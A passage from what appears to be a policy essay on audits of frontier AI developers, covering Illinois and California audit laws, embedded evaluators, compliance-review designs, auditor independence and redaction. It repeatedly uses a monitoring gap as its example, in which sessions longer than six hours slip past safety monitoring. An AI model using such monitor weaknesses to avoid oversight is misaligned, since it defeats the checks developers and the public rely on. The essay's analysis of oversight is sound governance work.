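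Illinois forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they are following their frameworks. If the company announced in August that the gap was closed before it was, it could be fined, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This gives some protection against false claims that a problem is fixed, but a company can avoid the risk of a fine by announcing nothing.

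Under the accord, the board committee must ensure that the problem is fixed, and it could set its own date for the repair. A committee that meets every quarter might hear about the auditor's finding in July and ask for progress in October. It would probably rely on the internal team to confirm that the repair worked, unless it paid the auditor to come back. Outsiders would see the finding in the Illinois report without a repair date, and under the accord any repair date would stay in the committee's private minutes.

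### Embedded evaluators

An outside evaluator who works inside a company all year could watch it fix the problems found. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators on 12 September 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Such evaluators can demand only what their contracts allow. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually negotiate a separate contract for each outside evaluator, the public rarely sees the terms, and developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. An embedded evaluator whose contract excluded planned fixes, as METR and Redwood's did, could work inside the company for a year and still be unable to report whether the monitoring gap had closed.

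The most useful right for studying repair times would be access to the developer's log of problems, including those its staff had found. An evaluator could then compare repair times for problems found by staff and by outsiders within the same repair system, as researchers could with the browsers' trackers. An evaluator with the right to demand a written repair date for each serious finding, and to publish the number of missed dates, could put some pressure on the company without revealing technical details.

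### Proposals for audits and compliance reviews

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out any materially significant deception, but the two highest levels aren't feasible yet. They recommend the first level, the best of current practice, as a baseline for all developers of advanced AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The level also affects how auditors verify a fix. In a low-level audit, the auditor might accept a screenshot of the new monitoring settings, while a more demanding audit would include a seven-hour test session.

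They also want audits to be continuous. Auditors would periodically do a full assessment of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, and a new release or serious incident would trigger another review. Automated checks would track things that change quickly. An audit's conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed. An automated check that sent a harmless test attack through the monitoring every day would date the repair to within 24 hours. But none of the paper's eight design principles covers how soon a company must fix a finding, and it would still be up to the company to act on the auditor's recommendations.

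A more direct link between findings and repairs comes from Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They discuss voluntary reviews of whether a company follows its own framework, which Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to commission. A company that fails can carry on as before, or it can delay certain actions, such as a release, until it complies. They suggest three approaches:

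| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| What the reviewer examines | How the company intends to govern itself | Governance, internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
| What the company delays | Nothing | Certain actions, until it complies in a few key areas | Certain actions, until it complies in key areas |
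| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist review would probably miss the monitoring gap, since organisation charts and published policies don't show what the software checks. The comprehensive review could find the gap and hold back the next model until engineers had closed it. Salem's owner was in a similar position after the shutdown, when it couldn't sell power until it had dealt with the NRC's list. The AI developer would be under less pressure, because it could keep selling its existing product with the gap open, and it would lose nothing by waiting if it had no release planned for six months.

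Homewood and colleagues consider several disclosure options, including a detailed public report that covers follow-up actions. Even in their comprehensive approach, they recommend only a public summary, with the details shared privately. Regularly publishing follow-up actions with dates would show outsiders how long repairs took, but only for problems that the reviewer had found.

### Who hires the auditor

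Under the Illinois act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the auditor may hope to be hired again the next year, which could make it lenient enough to accept "in progress" as an answer two years in a row. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, research into other ways of paying auditors, and a non-profit body to oversee them.

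They also want a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, in either direction. California adopted this in only one direction. Someone who worked for the company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months can't take part in the audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months afterwards. The final law bans such moves only during the audit, so an auditor could write a lenient report and start discussing a job with the company days later.

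California's law also sensibly forbids auditors to evaluate their own work. An auditor can describe a possible correction, as the law requires, but if it designs the new monitoring, another firm would have to audit that monitoring the following year.

### Secrecy and cost

Attackers would learn from a published report of an unrepaired monitoring gap to run sessions longer than six hours. Illinois therefore lets developers redact what they need to protect security and trade secrets, and stop auditors from copying documents or taking notes. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. These incidents show that the danger is real, but no rate can be calculated because there is no count of the companies and reviews that had no incident.

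Redaction also weakens the pressure to repair. Project Zero's deadline works partly because the vendor can't stop publication. In Illinois, the 30-day publication deadline applies whether or not the developer has fixed anything, but the developer makes the redactions and would almost certainly remove the details of an open gap, with good reason. The act gives state officials a redacted copy, and the fuller access they can request is also subject to redactions, although Cooley describes the state as receiving the audit report itself. A better rule for repairs would let the developer hide the technical details but require it to publish how many findings are open and how long each has been open.

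Audits also take time from engineers, some of whom would otherwise be fixing problems. Homewood and colleagues list reviewers' fees, staff interviews and legal checks among the costs, and warn that small companies may not be able to afford them. The revenue threshold in Illinois exempts those companies. For a larger developer, checking old findings would add a modest cost, since the auditor is already on site every year.

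### Whether the rules discourage looking

The law firm Cooley warns its clients that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in court. A company worried about this may want fewer written records of its problems. Cooley also suggests reviewing the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. If companies put their lawyers in charge of internal searches for faults, staff might still find and fix as many, but outsiders would find it much harder to learn how long the fixes took.

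The Illinois fines are probably too small to discourage developers much from looking for problems, though lawsuits and bad publicity could cost far more. The act offers nothing in return for self-reporting. Fines depend on the severity of the violation, and the attorney general or a court might be lenient, but a company can't count on that. EPA promises its discount in advance, on the condition that the company corrects the violation, usually within 60 days. A similar discount in Illinois would give developers a reason to disclose the gaps their staff find, and a deadline for fixing them if they wanted the discount. It would probably attract the easy repairs first, as EPA's seems to have done.

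Audits may also change what staff are willing to say. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and sometimes told reviewers about problems they had kept from senior managers. They also warn that employees may censor themselves if they think a reviewer will read what they write. Both could happen in the same company. If an engineer tells the auditor about the monitoring gap before telling a manager, the gap will appear in the report as the auditor's finding, even though the engineer already knew about it.
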